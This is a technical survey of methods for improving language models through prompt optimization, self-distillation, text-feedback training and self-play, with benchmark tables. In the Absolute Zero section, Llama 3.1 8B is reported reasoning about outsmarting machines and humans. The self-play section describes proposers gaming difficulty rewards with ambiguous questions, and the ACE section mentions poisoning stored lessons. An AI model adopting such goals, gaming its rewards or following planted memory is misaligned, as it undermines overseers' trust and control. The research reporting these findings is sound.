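GEPA did best where the model mainly needed to know how to approach the task. On AIME, where instructions are a poor substitute for mathematical skill, training the weights with GRPO worked better. R1-Zero's training used more than 200 times as many attempts as these GRPO runs, so the results do not show how the methods compare at a larger scale. GEPA also used written feedback, while GRPO received only scores. SDPO and RLTF avoid that disadvantage by training the weights on written feedback.

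Unlike weight updates, prompts developed with one model can also be used with another. Prompts that GEPA developed with Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score from 53.0% to 62.0%, compared with 65.2% for prompts developed with GPT-4.1 mini itself.

### Agentic Context Engineering: keeping the details

A system that repeatedly rewrites its memory can lose what it has learned. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports this in an agent that rewrote its whole memory after every task. At one step the memory held 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved with no memory.

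ACE stores lessons as separate items in a "playbook". A generator attempts tasks, a reflector draws lessons from the results, and a curator turns the lessons into new items. Ordinary code then adds these items to the playbook, so the language model never rewrites the whole text. Each item has counters for how often it helped or misled the generator, and the system removes near-duplicates.

On AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps such as email, ACE raised DeepSeek-V3.1's average score from 42.4% to 59.4%. GEPA reached 46.4% with four times as many rollouts. ACE still reached 57.2% without correct answers to learn from, because error messages showed which code had failed.

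Agrawal and colleagues count short prompts as an advantage, while Zhang and colleagues argue that models work better with long, detailed ones. Both can be right, because an agent that uses many apps needs more facts than one that answers questions from a few documents. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that short instructions often suit HotPotQA better. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a successor to ACE that varies prompt length by task, from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens.

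A long playbook increases the input cost of every step, although providers can store the processed text and reuse it. In a test with GPT-5.1, this reuse covered 91.8% of ACE's input tokens and cut the input cost by 82.6%.

### Learning to Self-Evolve: training the editor

GEPA and ACE rely on a model's existing ability to turn results into good advice. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Evolve*, trained this ability directly. Their editor, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, receives the current instructions and the results on ten problems, including the correct answers. It then rewrites the instructions, and its reward is the resulting change in accuracy:

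reward = accuracy after the edit − accuracy before it.

GRPO can reinforce an edit that lowers accuracy, because it compares each edit with the average of its group. Suppose the original instructions give 60% accuracy and four alternative edits lower it to 50%, 52%, 54% and 56%. The average is 53%, so GRPO reinforces the last two edits. Chen, Xu and colleagues compare each edit with the original 60%, so all four get a negative advantage. In their experiments, this method reached 67.3% on BIRD, a set of database questions, compared with 63.0% for GRPO's advantage.

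The next table shows how well an untrained copy of the 4B model answered questions when given instructions from different editors. MMLU-Redux is a set of academic multiple-choice questions.

| Editor | BIRD | MMLU-Redux |
|---|---|---|
| None (initial instructions) | 57.2% | 67.6% |
| Untrained 4B model | 62.2% | 71.2% |
| GEPA with the 4B model | 62.8% | 73.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.5% | 72.0% |
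| GPT-5 | 65.2% | 72.5% |
| Trained 4B model | 67.3% | 73.3% |

The gains were larger on BIRD, probably because all the questions in a group concern the same database, so a lesson from one often applies to the next. Each figure is the best of 25 rounds on the same 50 held-out problems per subject or database, which makes every editor look somewhat better than it would on new problems. The differences on MMLU-Redux are too small to rank the top editors with confidence.

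The same editor also raised the score from 57.7% to 64.4% for a 7B model already trained with reinforcement learning on BIRD's training data. Written instructions can therefore complement weight training by adding facts about a particular database to the general database skills held in the weights.

Because each edit builds on earlier ones, a bad edit can do lasting damage. On one database, a system that always edited the latest version fell from 56% to below 30% and never recovered. Chen, Xu and colleagues avoid this by keeping all earlier versions and returning to a better one when an edit fails.

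### Wrong and outdated lessons

Returning to an earlier version requires a reliable way to tell which version is better. Zhang and colleagues tested ACE on two financial tasks, with and without access to correct answers. FiNER involves labeling items in financial reports, and Formula involves calculations.

| Playbook | FiNER | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7% | 67.5% |
| Built in advance, with answers | 78.3% | 85.5% |
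| Built in advance, without answers | 71.1% | 83.0% |
| Built during the test, with answers | 76.7% | 76.5% |
| Built during the test, without answers | 67.3% | 78.5% |

When ACE had no correct answers to learn from, its playbook barely helped on FiNER if it was built in advance, and made results worse if it was built during the test. Results on Formula improved in every case, perhaps because a faulty calculation is easier to notice than a wrong label.

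Even irrelevant text in a prompt can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find a prompt that made GPT-5 mini perform worse without changing the task. The resulting prompt added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins, and cut accuracy on AIME 2025 from 76% to 10%. In most responses, the model copied the placeholder from the formatting instructions instead of filling in its answer.

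Tayal and colleagues warn that stored lessons can also go out of date when the environment changes, and that an attacker who plants a false lesson can influence later sessions.

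## Training on written feedback: SDPO and RL from text feedback

When a program fails its tests, a reward of 0 doesn't show which line caused the failure. But a test run usually produces more than a pass or a fail, such as an error message with a line number or the input that led to a wrong result. Reflexion and RLEF put this kind of text into the prompt for another attempt. Two methods from early 2026, SDPO and RLTF, train the weights on it so that the model does better on its first attempt, when the prompt contains no feedback.

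### SDPO: scoring an attempt again with hindsight

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, or SDPO. It uses one model in two roles. The student sees only the problem, while the teacher sees the problem and the feedback. One round has four steps:

1. The student attempts the problem.
2. The environment returns feedback, such as an error message. A correct solution from another attempt at the same problem can also serve as feedback.
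3. The system gives the teacher the problem, the feedback and the student's attempt. The teacher writes nothing new. At each position in the attempt, it assigns a probability to every possible next token.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.

If hₜ stands for the problem and the attempt up to position t, and f for the feedback, the loss is

L = Σₜ KL( π(· | hₜ) ‖ π(· | hₜ, f) ).

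The update treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed. Otherwise the loss could also fall because the teacher learned to ignore the feedback.

Reducing this loss amounts to following a policy gradient in which each candidate token w has its own advantage:

A(w) = log( π(w | hₜ, f) / π(w | hₜ) ).

Suppose the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.1. The token's advantage is log(0.1/0.5) ≈ −1.6, so training makes it less likely. If the student gives another token 0.1 and the teacher gives it 0.6, its advantage is about +1.8, even if the student didn't choose it. SDPO calculates about 100 advantages at every position, one for each of the student's most likely tokens, while GRPO calculates one for the whole attempt.

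In one example, Qwen3-8B was asked to write a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. It wrote "return list(range(1, n + 1))", and the feedback was "Don't include n." With this feedback in the prompt, the model's probabilities barely changed for most of the program but changed clearly at the tokens that set the end of the range, where "n" alone would have been correct. The feedback contained no corrected program, so the model had to infer which tokens were wrong.

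SDPO needs no extra attempts. Scoring an existing text is also much faster than writing one, because the model can process all positions at once.

#### Keeping the teacher stable

When the student and the teacher share weights, every update to the student also changes the teacher. Hübotter and colleagues found that with this setup, accuracy on a set of programming problems peaked at 36.1% and training eventually diverged. Accuracy reached 48.8% with a teacher frozen at the start, 49.3% with a teacher that used a running average of the student's weights, and 50.6% with one that blended the current model with the original. Freezing the teacher therefore gave most of the improvement, and letting it change within limits added at most 1.8 points.

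The researchers also replaced the KL divergence with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each of the two distributions with their average. This keeps the loss bounded even when the model gives a token almost no probability in one role but not in the other.

Accuracy also depends on what the teacher's prompt contains. After 60 training steps, it was 39.9% with error output alone, 42.6% with a correct solution from the same group of attempts, and 48.3% with both. Adding the student's failed attempt lowered accuracy to 44.5%, because the teacher then tended to stick to that attempt.

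#### Results

The main test used the 131 problems in LiveCodeBench v6. SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's score from 27.9% to 48.8%, while GRPO reached 41.2%. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated attempts. Part of the gain came from the information in the feedback and part from assigning credit to individual tokens. When the researchers averaged the token advantages into one number per attempt, SDPO still beat GRPO, but by a smaller margin.

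On science questions and tool use, the environment returned only a reward, so SDPO used correct attempts as feedback for failed ones. Across five subjects and two models, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%. About 70% of the average difference came from one of the ten comparisons, chemistry with the open model Olmo3-7B, where SDPO scored 80.0% and GRPO 56.7%. In biology, GRPO did better with both models.

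SDPO depends on how well the model can interpret feedback. Its lead over GRPO grew with model size, and it did worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B. On Qwen3-0.6B, combining the two methods' advantages, with 90% of the weight on GRPO's, worked clearly better than SDPO alone.

Hübotter and colleagues also trained the model on single problems until it solved them. They chose nine problems that Qwen3-8B had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 attempts and that at least one of the compared methods could solve. SDPO needed about a third as many attempts to reach a 22% chance of success as either independent sampling or a long conversation that kept the feedback in the prompt. After 2,750 attempts, the success rate was 53.2% for SDPO, 41.5% for sampling and 35.6% for the conversation.

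GRPO cannot start learning on such a problem until the model has solved it. SDPO could start before then, even though the teacher's own success rate was zero on most of the problems at the start. Apparently a teacher can usefully correct a program without being able to write a correct one.

### RLTF: feedback during training only

A model can use a compiler whenever it writes code, but it usually has no person available to criticize its drafts. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) study how a model can learn from critiques that are available only during training, which they call RL from text feedback (RLTF). The model answers, receives a critique and revises its answer during training, but gets only one attempt in use.

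Ordinary reinforcement learning over both attempts mostly taught the model to revise. On Knights and Knaves, a puzzle about who is lying, the model's first answers were correct 35.2% of the time after this training and 37.3% after GRPO on single attempts. The researchers therefore developed two ways to use critiques to improve first answers.

#### Learning from the revised answer

RLTF-SD, the self-distillation method, trains the model to produce the revised answer y₁ directly from the original problem x:

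update = (R(y₁) − b) ∇ log π(y₁ | x).

SDPO re-scores the failed attempt, whereas RLTF-SD learns from a revised one. RLTF-SD also keeps the reward R, so the model isn't trained to imitate a revision that is still wrong.

The choice of the baseline b matters because with GRPO's baseline, the average reward of the revisions, the model would learn less as the critiques improve. Suppose one of four first answers is correct, and after the critiques all four revisions are correct. The average reward is 1, so every advantage is 1 − 1 = 0, and the model learns nothing from four good examples. In groups of eight, all the revisions are correct 66% of the time if each has a 95% chance of being correct, and 92% of the time if each has a 99% chance.

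Song and colleagues instead use the average reward of the first answers as the baseline b. In the example, b is 0.25, so each revision has an advantage of 0.75. The signal from correct revisions disappears only when all the first answers are also correct, and by then the model no longer needs the critique.

The revised answers come from a model that saw the critique, so a strict policy gradient would weight each one by the ratio of its probability without the critique to its probability with it. This ratio is a product over all tokens, so a 500-token answer gets a weight of 0.007 if every token is 1% less likely without the critique, and 145 if every token is 1% more likely. Song and colleagues found that such weights made training unstable, even with clipping. Leaving them out biased the update but worked better.

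#### Predicting the critique

RLTF-FM, the feedback modeling method, adds a second task to ordinary training over two attempts. The model sees a problem and its own answer and learns to predict the critique c, with the loss

−log π(c | x, y).

Song and colleagues argue that predicting criticism improves answers because it provides a training signal when rewards are rare, as they are at the start. A model that succeeds with probability ε needs on the order of 1/ε attempts to estimate even one component of the gradient, or about 30 for a puzzle it solves 3.4% of the time. Every critique, by contrast, contains many tokens to learn from, and predicting them requires the model to represent what is wrong with an answer. Their mathematical analysis supports this explanation for a simplified model and a fixed set of attempts.

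After training, the model can also criticize and revise its own answers, which raised accuracy further for a few rounds before the gains leveled off.

#### Results and the role of the critic

These experiments used Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows results for first answers without feedback. A language model scored the writing tasks out of 10.

| Task | Before training | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts | RLTF-SD | RLTF-FM |
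|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH-500 | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5% | 4.2% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.2 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 8.4 |
| WritingBench | 5.7 | 5.9 | 6.3 | 6.7 | 6.4 |

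The gains are large on puzzles and stories, where the test tasks resemble the training tasks, and smaller in mathematics. The critiques came from a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, about 30 times as many as the student, so some of the improvement is probably distillation from a stronger model. Replacing each critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct made RLTF-SD clearly worse. This confirms that the content of the critiques mattered, but it doesn't show that a model could have supplied that content for itself.

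### A confident teacher and a hesitant student

SDPO's answers were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's. On one chemistry question, the GRPO model wrote 5,549 tokens, used "Wait" 25 times and chose the wrong option, while the SDPO model wrote 764 tokens and chose the right one. Hübotter and colleagues regard much of the longer reasoning as superficial. But Kim, Luo and colleagues found that in mathematics the same shortening can remove reasoning the model needs (*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, 2026).

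The researchers first gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model different amounts of help on 100 problems and counted how often it used ten words that express doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check".

| Added to the prompt | Correct | Tokens per answer | Words of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| A solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
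| The full solution with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers it had written with access to the full solution. Its score on AIME 2024 fell from 54.8% to 20.2%. When they instead used 800 correct answers it had written without help, the score fell only to 51.0%. The answers written with access to the solution resemble STaR's hinted solutions.

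SDPO had a similar effect. With the full solution in the teacher's prompt, the model's performance on AIME 2024 fell by about 40%, while GRPO improved it slightly. Kim and colleagues then tested whether the missing words were a cause by running GRPO with a penalty on the ten words. Again the answers became shorter and less accurate, but the drop was smaller than with SDPO, perhaps because a model can express doubt in many other ways.

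#### Why the advantage penalizes checking

A review of on-policy self-distillation, the family of methods in which a model learns from a better-informed copy of itself, describes how SDPO's advantage can produce this effect. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, point out that the log ratio is a pointwise mutual information, a measure of how strongly a token and the teacher's extra information go together. If the model's probabilities are consistent, Bayes' rule gives

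A(w) = log( p(f | hₜ, w) / p(f | hₜ) ).

A token therefore has a high advantage if it makes the solution in the teacher's prompt easier to predict, whether or not it helps a student who has never seen that solution. Suppose the student has just taken a doubtful step and gives "wait" a probability of 30%, while the teacher, with the answer in its prompt, gives it 3%. The advantage is log(0.03/0.30) ≈ −2.3, so the update makes the student less likely to stop and check its work, even though checking may be its best move.

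Self-distillation can also make solutions less varied. In one result that Robert and Qader cite, it raised Qwen3-8B's pass@1 from 71.9% to 73.4% while pass@16 fell from 83.6% to 78.5%. The teacher's prompt includes a correct solution drawn at random, which is usually of the most common kind, so training makes that kind even more common.

#### Restoring the doubt was not enough

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Thinking Collapse in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, looked for the tokens where the damage occurs. They used OPSD, a method that resembles SDPO, except that its teacher is usually a frozen copy of the model and sees a reference solution to the problem. With OPSD, Qwen3-1.7B's score on AIME 2025 fell from 38.1% to 33.9%, and its use of words expressing doubt fell from 10.3 to 7.9 per thousand tokens. About 95% of these words occurred in the half of positions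 where the student was least certain of the next token.

When Peng and colleagues excluded those positions from the loss, the words returned to 10.7 per thousand, but accuracy stayed at 33.9%. This weakens the simplest version of Kim and colleagues' explanation. Peng and colleagues argue that the student needs both its doubts and the teacher's corrections, which often concern the same positions. Their remedy therefore uses a mixed target,

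U π₀ + (1 − U) π_teacher,

where π₀ is the original model and U rises at uncertain positions where the teacher would strongly suppress the student's token. It improved average accuracy by up to 4.1 points over ordinary OPSD.

### Does the teacher use the extra information?

If self-distillation works because the teacher has seen the solution, giving the teacher a solution to a different problem should not help. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested this with OPSD on five models in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*. The table gives the change in average accuracy on four mathematics competitions, in percentage points.

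| In the teacher's prompt | Attempts up to 256 tokens | Attempts up to 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The correct solution | +0.9 | −1.0 |
| A solution to an unrelated problem | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| Only the correct answer | −3.7 | −5.0 |

With longer attempts, the unrelated solution did as well as the correct one. On problems with whole-number answers, Qwen3-1.7B improved from 34.0% to 39.9% when the teacher was given correct answers and to 42.2% when it was given wrong ones, but OLMo-3-7B-Think got worse in both cases.

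Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, identified a likely source of OPSD's gains. Qwen3 models have a thinking mode, in which they reason at length before answering, and the usual OPSD setup trains a student with thinking switched off to match a teacher with thinking switched on. The researchers varied the teacher's mode and the solution separately. Without thinking, Qwen3-8B originally averaged 19.3% on three competitions. After training, still with thinking off, it scored as follows:

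| In the teacher's prompt | Teacher's thinking on | Teacher's thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| The correct solution | 33.1% | 19.5% |
| A solution to another problem | 33.2% | 19.1% |
| No solution | 44.6% | 20.4% |

The large gains required a teacher with thinking mode on, and they were smaller when the teacher was shown the correct solution. The student had mostly learned to reason at length with its thinking mode off. This is useful, but the original model could already reason at length if thinking mode was turned on.

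OPSD can also sharply reduce a model's performance if used at the wrong stage of training. Li, Xue and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter base model, which then scored 34.7% in mathematics. Further training with OPSD reduced the score to 2.0%, while training with GRPO instead left it at 33.7%.

### Results on new problems

These findings concern OPSD more than SDPO. SDPO's best-known result was in programming, but that experiment used the same 131 problems for training and testing. Only half of each problem's tests were available during training, so the final score measured whether programs passed extra tests for problems the model had already trained on.

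Adhinarta and colleagues split the problems into two halves, trained on one and tested on both. They first confirmed the original finding that SDPO is ahead of GRPO on the training problems after 80 steps. The changes after 200 steps, in percentage points, were quite different for new problems:

| Model | SDPO, unseen tests for training problems | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
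| Qwen3-8B | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

GRPO also overtook SDPO on the training problems after about 160 steps with both Qwen models, although SDPO had improved faster at first.

In science and tool use, models trained with SDPO and GRPO reached similar accuracy on new questions from the subject they had trained on, 66.1% for SDPO and 67.0% for GRPO. But training on any one of the four sciences with SDPO lowered average accuracy on the other subjects by 7.1 to 16.6 points, whereas GRPO raised it by about 1 point. Training on tool use instead raised accuracy on the other subjects slightly with SDPO and lowered it slightly with GRPO.

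Adhinarta and colleagues then examined the updates themselves. They proved that self-distillation follows the policy gradient on a problem if the teacher matches an ideal distribution,

π\*(y) ∝ π(y) exp( R(y)/β ),

which is the student's own distribution with extra weight on rewarded answers. A real teacher need not resemble it. The researchers compared each method's update with the policy gradient on new problems, using cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction and a negative value means that a small step would lower the expected reward. For Qwen3-8B in programming, GRPO scored +0.12 and SDPO −0.17. SDPO's similarity was lower than GRPO's on the other two models as well, though slightly positive. These measurements apply to the start of training. SDPO's updates were also far more consistent between runs than GRPO's, so it does reduce noise, but toward a direction that may not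 help.

### What defenders can answer

Some of SDPO's results hold up despite this criticism. In the single-problem experiments, the goal is to solve one given problem, so specializing in it is no drawback. In chemistry, Adhinarta and colleagues themselves measured 77.7% for SDPO and 68.9% for GRPO on new questions. Kim and colleagues note that the chemistry questions come from only six types, and a confident, practiced routine may suit such questions well.

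The programming split was also a hard test because it left only about 65 training problems. Kim and colleagues found that SDPO's performance on new mathematics problems dropped most when it trained on few problems. But GRPO improved with the same 65 programming problems, and SDPO remained below the original model in mathematics even with about 14,000 training problems.

A stronger argument for OPSD is that it needs less compute. Li, Xue and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B in mathematics for 50 steps with each method. OPSD raised accuracy from 34.0% to 38.0% in 0.66 GPU-hours, while GRPO raised it to 37.1% in 114 GPU-hours. But OPSD lowered average accuracy in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Training on short attempts helps save compute and may also work better. The teacher and student differ most near the beginning of an answer, and training on the first 256 tokens worked better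 than training on the last 256 of a longer attempt.

#### Less revealing feedback

Many of the failures occurred when the teacher's prompt contained a complete solution, but feedback on a specific mistake reveals less. Robert and Qader describe a comparison between training with the reference solution and training with a critique that copied the student's correct steps and rewrote only the wrong ones. Training with the critique scored 5.27 points higher. The full solution changed the teacher's probabilities throughout the answer, while the critique changed them mainly at the errors. Kim and colleagues also found that performance fell less when they removed the reasoning from the solution.

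How fast the teacher should change seems to depend on the task. Hübotter and colleagues got slightly better programming results with a slowly changing teacher than with a frozen one. In mathematics, Kim and colleagues found that a changing teacher made the losses worse, because the student's growing confidence carried over to the teacher.

#### Training the teacher

SDPO assumes that the model can already interpret feedback. Li, Nijkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation*, train this ability too. Their method, VPD, alternates between two kinds of update. One trains the teacher toward the ideal distribution π\*, using the score

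s(y) = β log( π_teacher(y | x, f) / π(y | x) ),

which is β times the sum of SDPO's advantages over the tokens of an attempt. The update raises this score for correct attempts and lowers it for incorrect ones. The other kind of update moves the student toward the teacher, as in SDPO. There is one teacher update for every five student updates, and both roles share one set of weights.

The gap in score between correct and incorrect attempts shrank during ordinary SDPO training, making the teacher less able to distinguish them, but grew with VPD. On LiveCodeBench v6, Qwen3-8B reached 49.6% with VPD, 47.3% with SDPO and 45.6% with GRPO. These runs followed SDPO's original setup, so they don't show how well VPD works on new programming problems. The average score across four sciences was 77.2% for VPD, 74.4% for SDPO and 73.1% for GRPO. VPD took 30% to 55% longer to run than SDPO. It still did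 worse than GRPO in mathematics and when training started from a base model, although it delayed the collapse that occurred with SDPO in both cases.

VPD and RLTF-SD both use the reward to check the written feedback, whereas SDPO's loss has no term to correct a teacher that gives the wrong tokens higher probability. RLTF's mathematics results also come from problems outside its training sets. The critics' experiments cover SDPO and OPSD, so it remains unknown whether RLTF would suppress useful expressions of doubt in a model that reasons at length. Song and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, which expressed less doubt to begin with.

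## Self-play on software and formal proofs, and why it often collapses

SDPO and RLTF train a model on problems that somebody has supplied. In self-play, a model also sets the problems. A proposer writes tasks, a solver attempts them, and both learn from the results. Unlike the 2022 puzzle loop, self-play gives the proposer its own reward, so in principle the tasks can get harder as the solver improves.

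### Absolute Zero: hiding one part of a program's run

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained one language model in both roles. They gave it no training problems, only a single example program that returns its input unchanged. Each task starts from a Python program, an input and the resulting output, and hides one of the three. Take a program that returns the second-largest number in a list, so that [3, 9, 4] gives 4:

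- In deduction, the solver sees the program and the input and predicts the output, 4.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output and finds an input. Any input that gives 4 counts, including [4, 5].
- In induction, it sees a short description and half of a set of inputs and outputs, and writes the program. The other half stays hidden, so a program that merely lists the visible cases fails.

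A Python interpreter checks the proposals as well as the answers. It runs each proposed program and rejects any that fails, uses certain risky packages, or gives different outputs on two runs. For deduction tasks, the program's output becomes the answer key, so the proposer can set a task without knowing the answer.

The proposer's reward depends on r̄, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. It is 1 − r̄ if some attempts succeed and others fail, and 0 if all succeed or all fail. If the solver makes n attempts and each succeeds with probability p, the expected reward is

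1 − p − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With eight attempts, the average reward is highest, at 0.65, for a task the solver gets right about 26% of the time. The average reward is 0.10 for a task the solver gets right 90% of the time. For a task the solver gets right 1% of the time, it is 0.07, because all eight attempts usually fail.

The next table compares Absolute Zero with two systems that learned from human-selected problems, Open-Reasoner-Zero in mathematics and AceCoder in programming. The scores are averages over three coding and six mathematics benchmarks.

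| Model | Training problems from people | Code | Math | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | – | 52.0% | 27.5% | 39.8% |
| with Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 | 55.6% | 41.6% | 48.6% |
| with Absolute Zero | 0 | 55.2% | 38.4% | 46.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | – | 56.6% | 23.9% | 40.2% |
| with AceCoder | 22,000 | 60.0% | 28.5% | 44.3% |
| with Absolute Zero | 0 | 61.6% | 39.1% | 50.4% |

Zhao and colleagues emphasize that their best model beat the previous best by 1.8 points, but this compares models with different starting points. When both methods started from plain Qwen2.5-7B, training on human-selected mathematics did 1.8 points better than self-play. More strikingly, practice on small programs raised mathematics scores by 10.9 and 15.2 points. Part of this gain may come from better presentation of answers, as in other experiments with Qwen models.

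Larger models gained more. A 3-billion-parameter coder model gained 5.7 points, the 7-billion model 10.2 and the 14-billion model 13.2. Llama 3.1 8B gained only 3.2, and it also produced disturbing reasoning about a plan to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues took this to mean that such systems still need oversight.

Training the proposer mattered fairly little. Training only the solver lowered the 7B base model's overall score from 46.8% to 45.4%. Removing past tasks from the proposer's prompt, where they serve as examples not to repeat, lowered it to 43.8%.

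### R-Zero: self-play without a checker

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, applied the idea to mathematics questions in ordinary language, which no interpreter can check. R-Zero trains two copies of a model separately, one as proposer and one as solver. The solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label, as in TTRL. If a share p̂ of the answers agree with the label, the proposer's reward is

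1 − 2|p̂ − ½|,

minus a penalty for questions worded like others in the same batch. The reward peaks when half of the answers agree. The system then keeps questions on which three to seven of the ten answers agree, and trains the solver on them.

Qwen3-4B-Base's score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6% to 49.1% in three rounds, then fell to 46.5% in the fourth. A model with 0.6 billion parameters peaked after the first round. As the questions got harder, the share of labels that were correct, judged against GPT-4o's answers, fell from 79% in the first round to 69% in the second and 63% in the third.

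### Self-play SWE-RL: breaking and repairing real software

A model that plays against a Python interpreter can learn a lot about Python but little about how people build large programs. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, therefore set the game inside real repositories. Unlike the original SWE-RL, which compared patches with a developer's fix, this system runs the code. It receives a repository with its dependencies installed, and no bug reports or instructions for running the tests. One model, with 32 billion parameters, plays both roles:

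1. As the injector, it explores the repository, finds out how to run the tests, and writes a script that reports which ones pass.
2. It writes a patch that breaks the code, so that some of those tests fail.
3. It writes a second patch that removes or weakens tests, which hides the bug.
4. A program checks the bug, and discards it if the steps cannot be reproduced.
5. As the solver, the model receives the broken code and the second patch in reverse. This shows which tests it has to satisfy.
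6. The system restores the original test files and runs them on the solver's repair.

Suppose a repository contains a date library. The injector deletes the code for leap years, along with the test that February 29, 2024 is a valid date. The solver gets the deleted test as its problem statement, instead of a bug report in English. Wei and colleagues chose tests because there is no reliable automatic way to judge whether a written description is good. The system restores the test files so that the solver can't pass by editing them, and erases the version history so that the solver can't look up the original code.

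To pass the checks in step 4, the bug must make a minimum number of passing tests fail, and the second patch must hide some of those failures. Every file in the bug patch must also contribute to the bug. The system tests this by restoring one file at a time and checking that at least one failing test now passes.

#### Rewards and second-order bugs

The solver earns +1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise. An invalid bug earns the injector −1. For a valid one, the reward depends on the solve rate s:

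1 − 1.8s if 0 < s < 1, and −0.8 if s is 0 or 1.

If the solver makes eight attempts, a bug that it fixes once earns a reward of 0.775, and one that it fixes four times earns 0.1. For valid bugs, this reward equals Absolute Zero's reward multiplied by 1.8, minus 0.8, so both rewards rank the bugs in the same order.

Failed repairs provide more tasks. If the solver restores most of the leap-year code but treats 1900 as a leap year, the system can use the resulting broken program as a new task, called a second-order bug. These bugs resemble the mistakes programmers make while writing code, whereas first-order bugs are often just deleted code. The system stops at the second order because further rounds would be more likely to repeat existing bugs.

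#### Comparison with human-written issues

Self-play raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 harder problems. Both benchmarks describe bugs in English, and the model had seen no such descriptions during self-play training. For comparison, Wei and colleagues trained the same model on human-written issues with ready-made tests, using the same repositories and settings. The self-play version scored higher on both benchmarks throughout training.

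The system still relied on human knowledge. The tests that define each bug have to exist in the original repository, so in practice the developers' work determines what counts as correct. Self-play takes over selecting and describing individual problems. It can also create many different bugs in one repository, which may explain part of its lead.

In two further experiments, models trained on only one of the two roles. A model that only injected bugs got worse at fixing them. A model that only repaired bugs, using valid and solvable ones from earlier self-play, did worse than one trained with full self-play. Wei and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that full self-play keeps changing the supply of bugs and that the model also learns by creating them, since it has to understand which code the tests depend on.

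#### One-line bugs

How much self-play helped depended on the injector's instructions. When Wei and colleagues only asked for bugs, the model made trivial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. Self-play still helped, but asking the model to remove substantial pieces of code worked better, because the solver had to reconstruct what was missing. They got the best results by mixing this prompt with one that asked the model to undo past changes from the project's history.

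The difficulty reward had almost no effect. A simpler reward of +1 for any valid bug and −1 for an invalid one worked nearly as well. One reason is that the difficulty reward is noisy. A bug that the solver can fix 25% of the time has a 10% chance of surviving eight attempts, and then it gets the same −0.8 as an impossible one. A single number also gives the injector little indication of what made a bug hard. Absolute Zero likewise showed only a small loss when its proposer was not trained. Together, these results suggest that rewards for difficulty contribute less to self-play than a varied supply of checked tasks.

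### Why self-play levels off

A language model that proposes tasks has far more freedom than an opponent in AlphaZero's games. It can earn a reward for difficulty by writing tasks that are confusing, repetitive or needlessly complicated.

#### Questions with no good answer

In R-Zero, for example, the proposer can get as much reward for a badly worded question as for a good hard one. If the question has two possible readings and the solver's answers split evenly between them, p̂ is ½ and the proposer gets the full reward.

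*Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, to examine 200 of R-Zero's questions from each of five rounds. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% to 39.5%. Filtering by agreement lowered the share further, and only 27.6% of the questions kept in the fifth round were valid. Huang and colleagues had expected the filter to remove badly posed questions, and it did improve the solver in their own three-round experiments. The filter discards both questions on which the answers scatter widely and clear questions on which the answers agree.

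To measure the damage from invalid questions, Li and colleagues took 1,273 questions, 507 of them invalid, and had GPT-5.6-Sol repair the invalid ones while changing their difficulty as little as possible. A solver trained on the repaired set averaged 49.9% in mathematics, compared with 46.5% for one trained on the original set.

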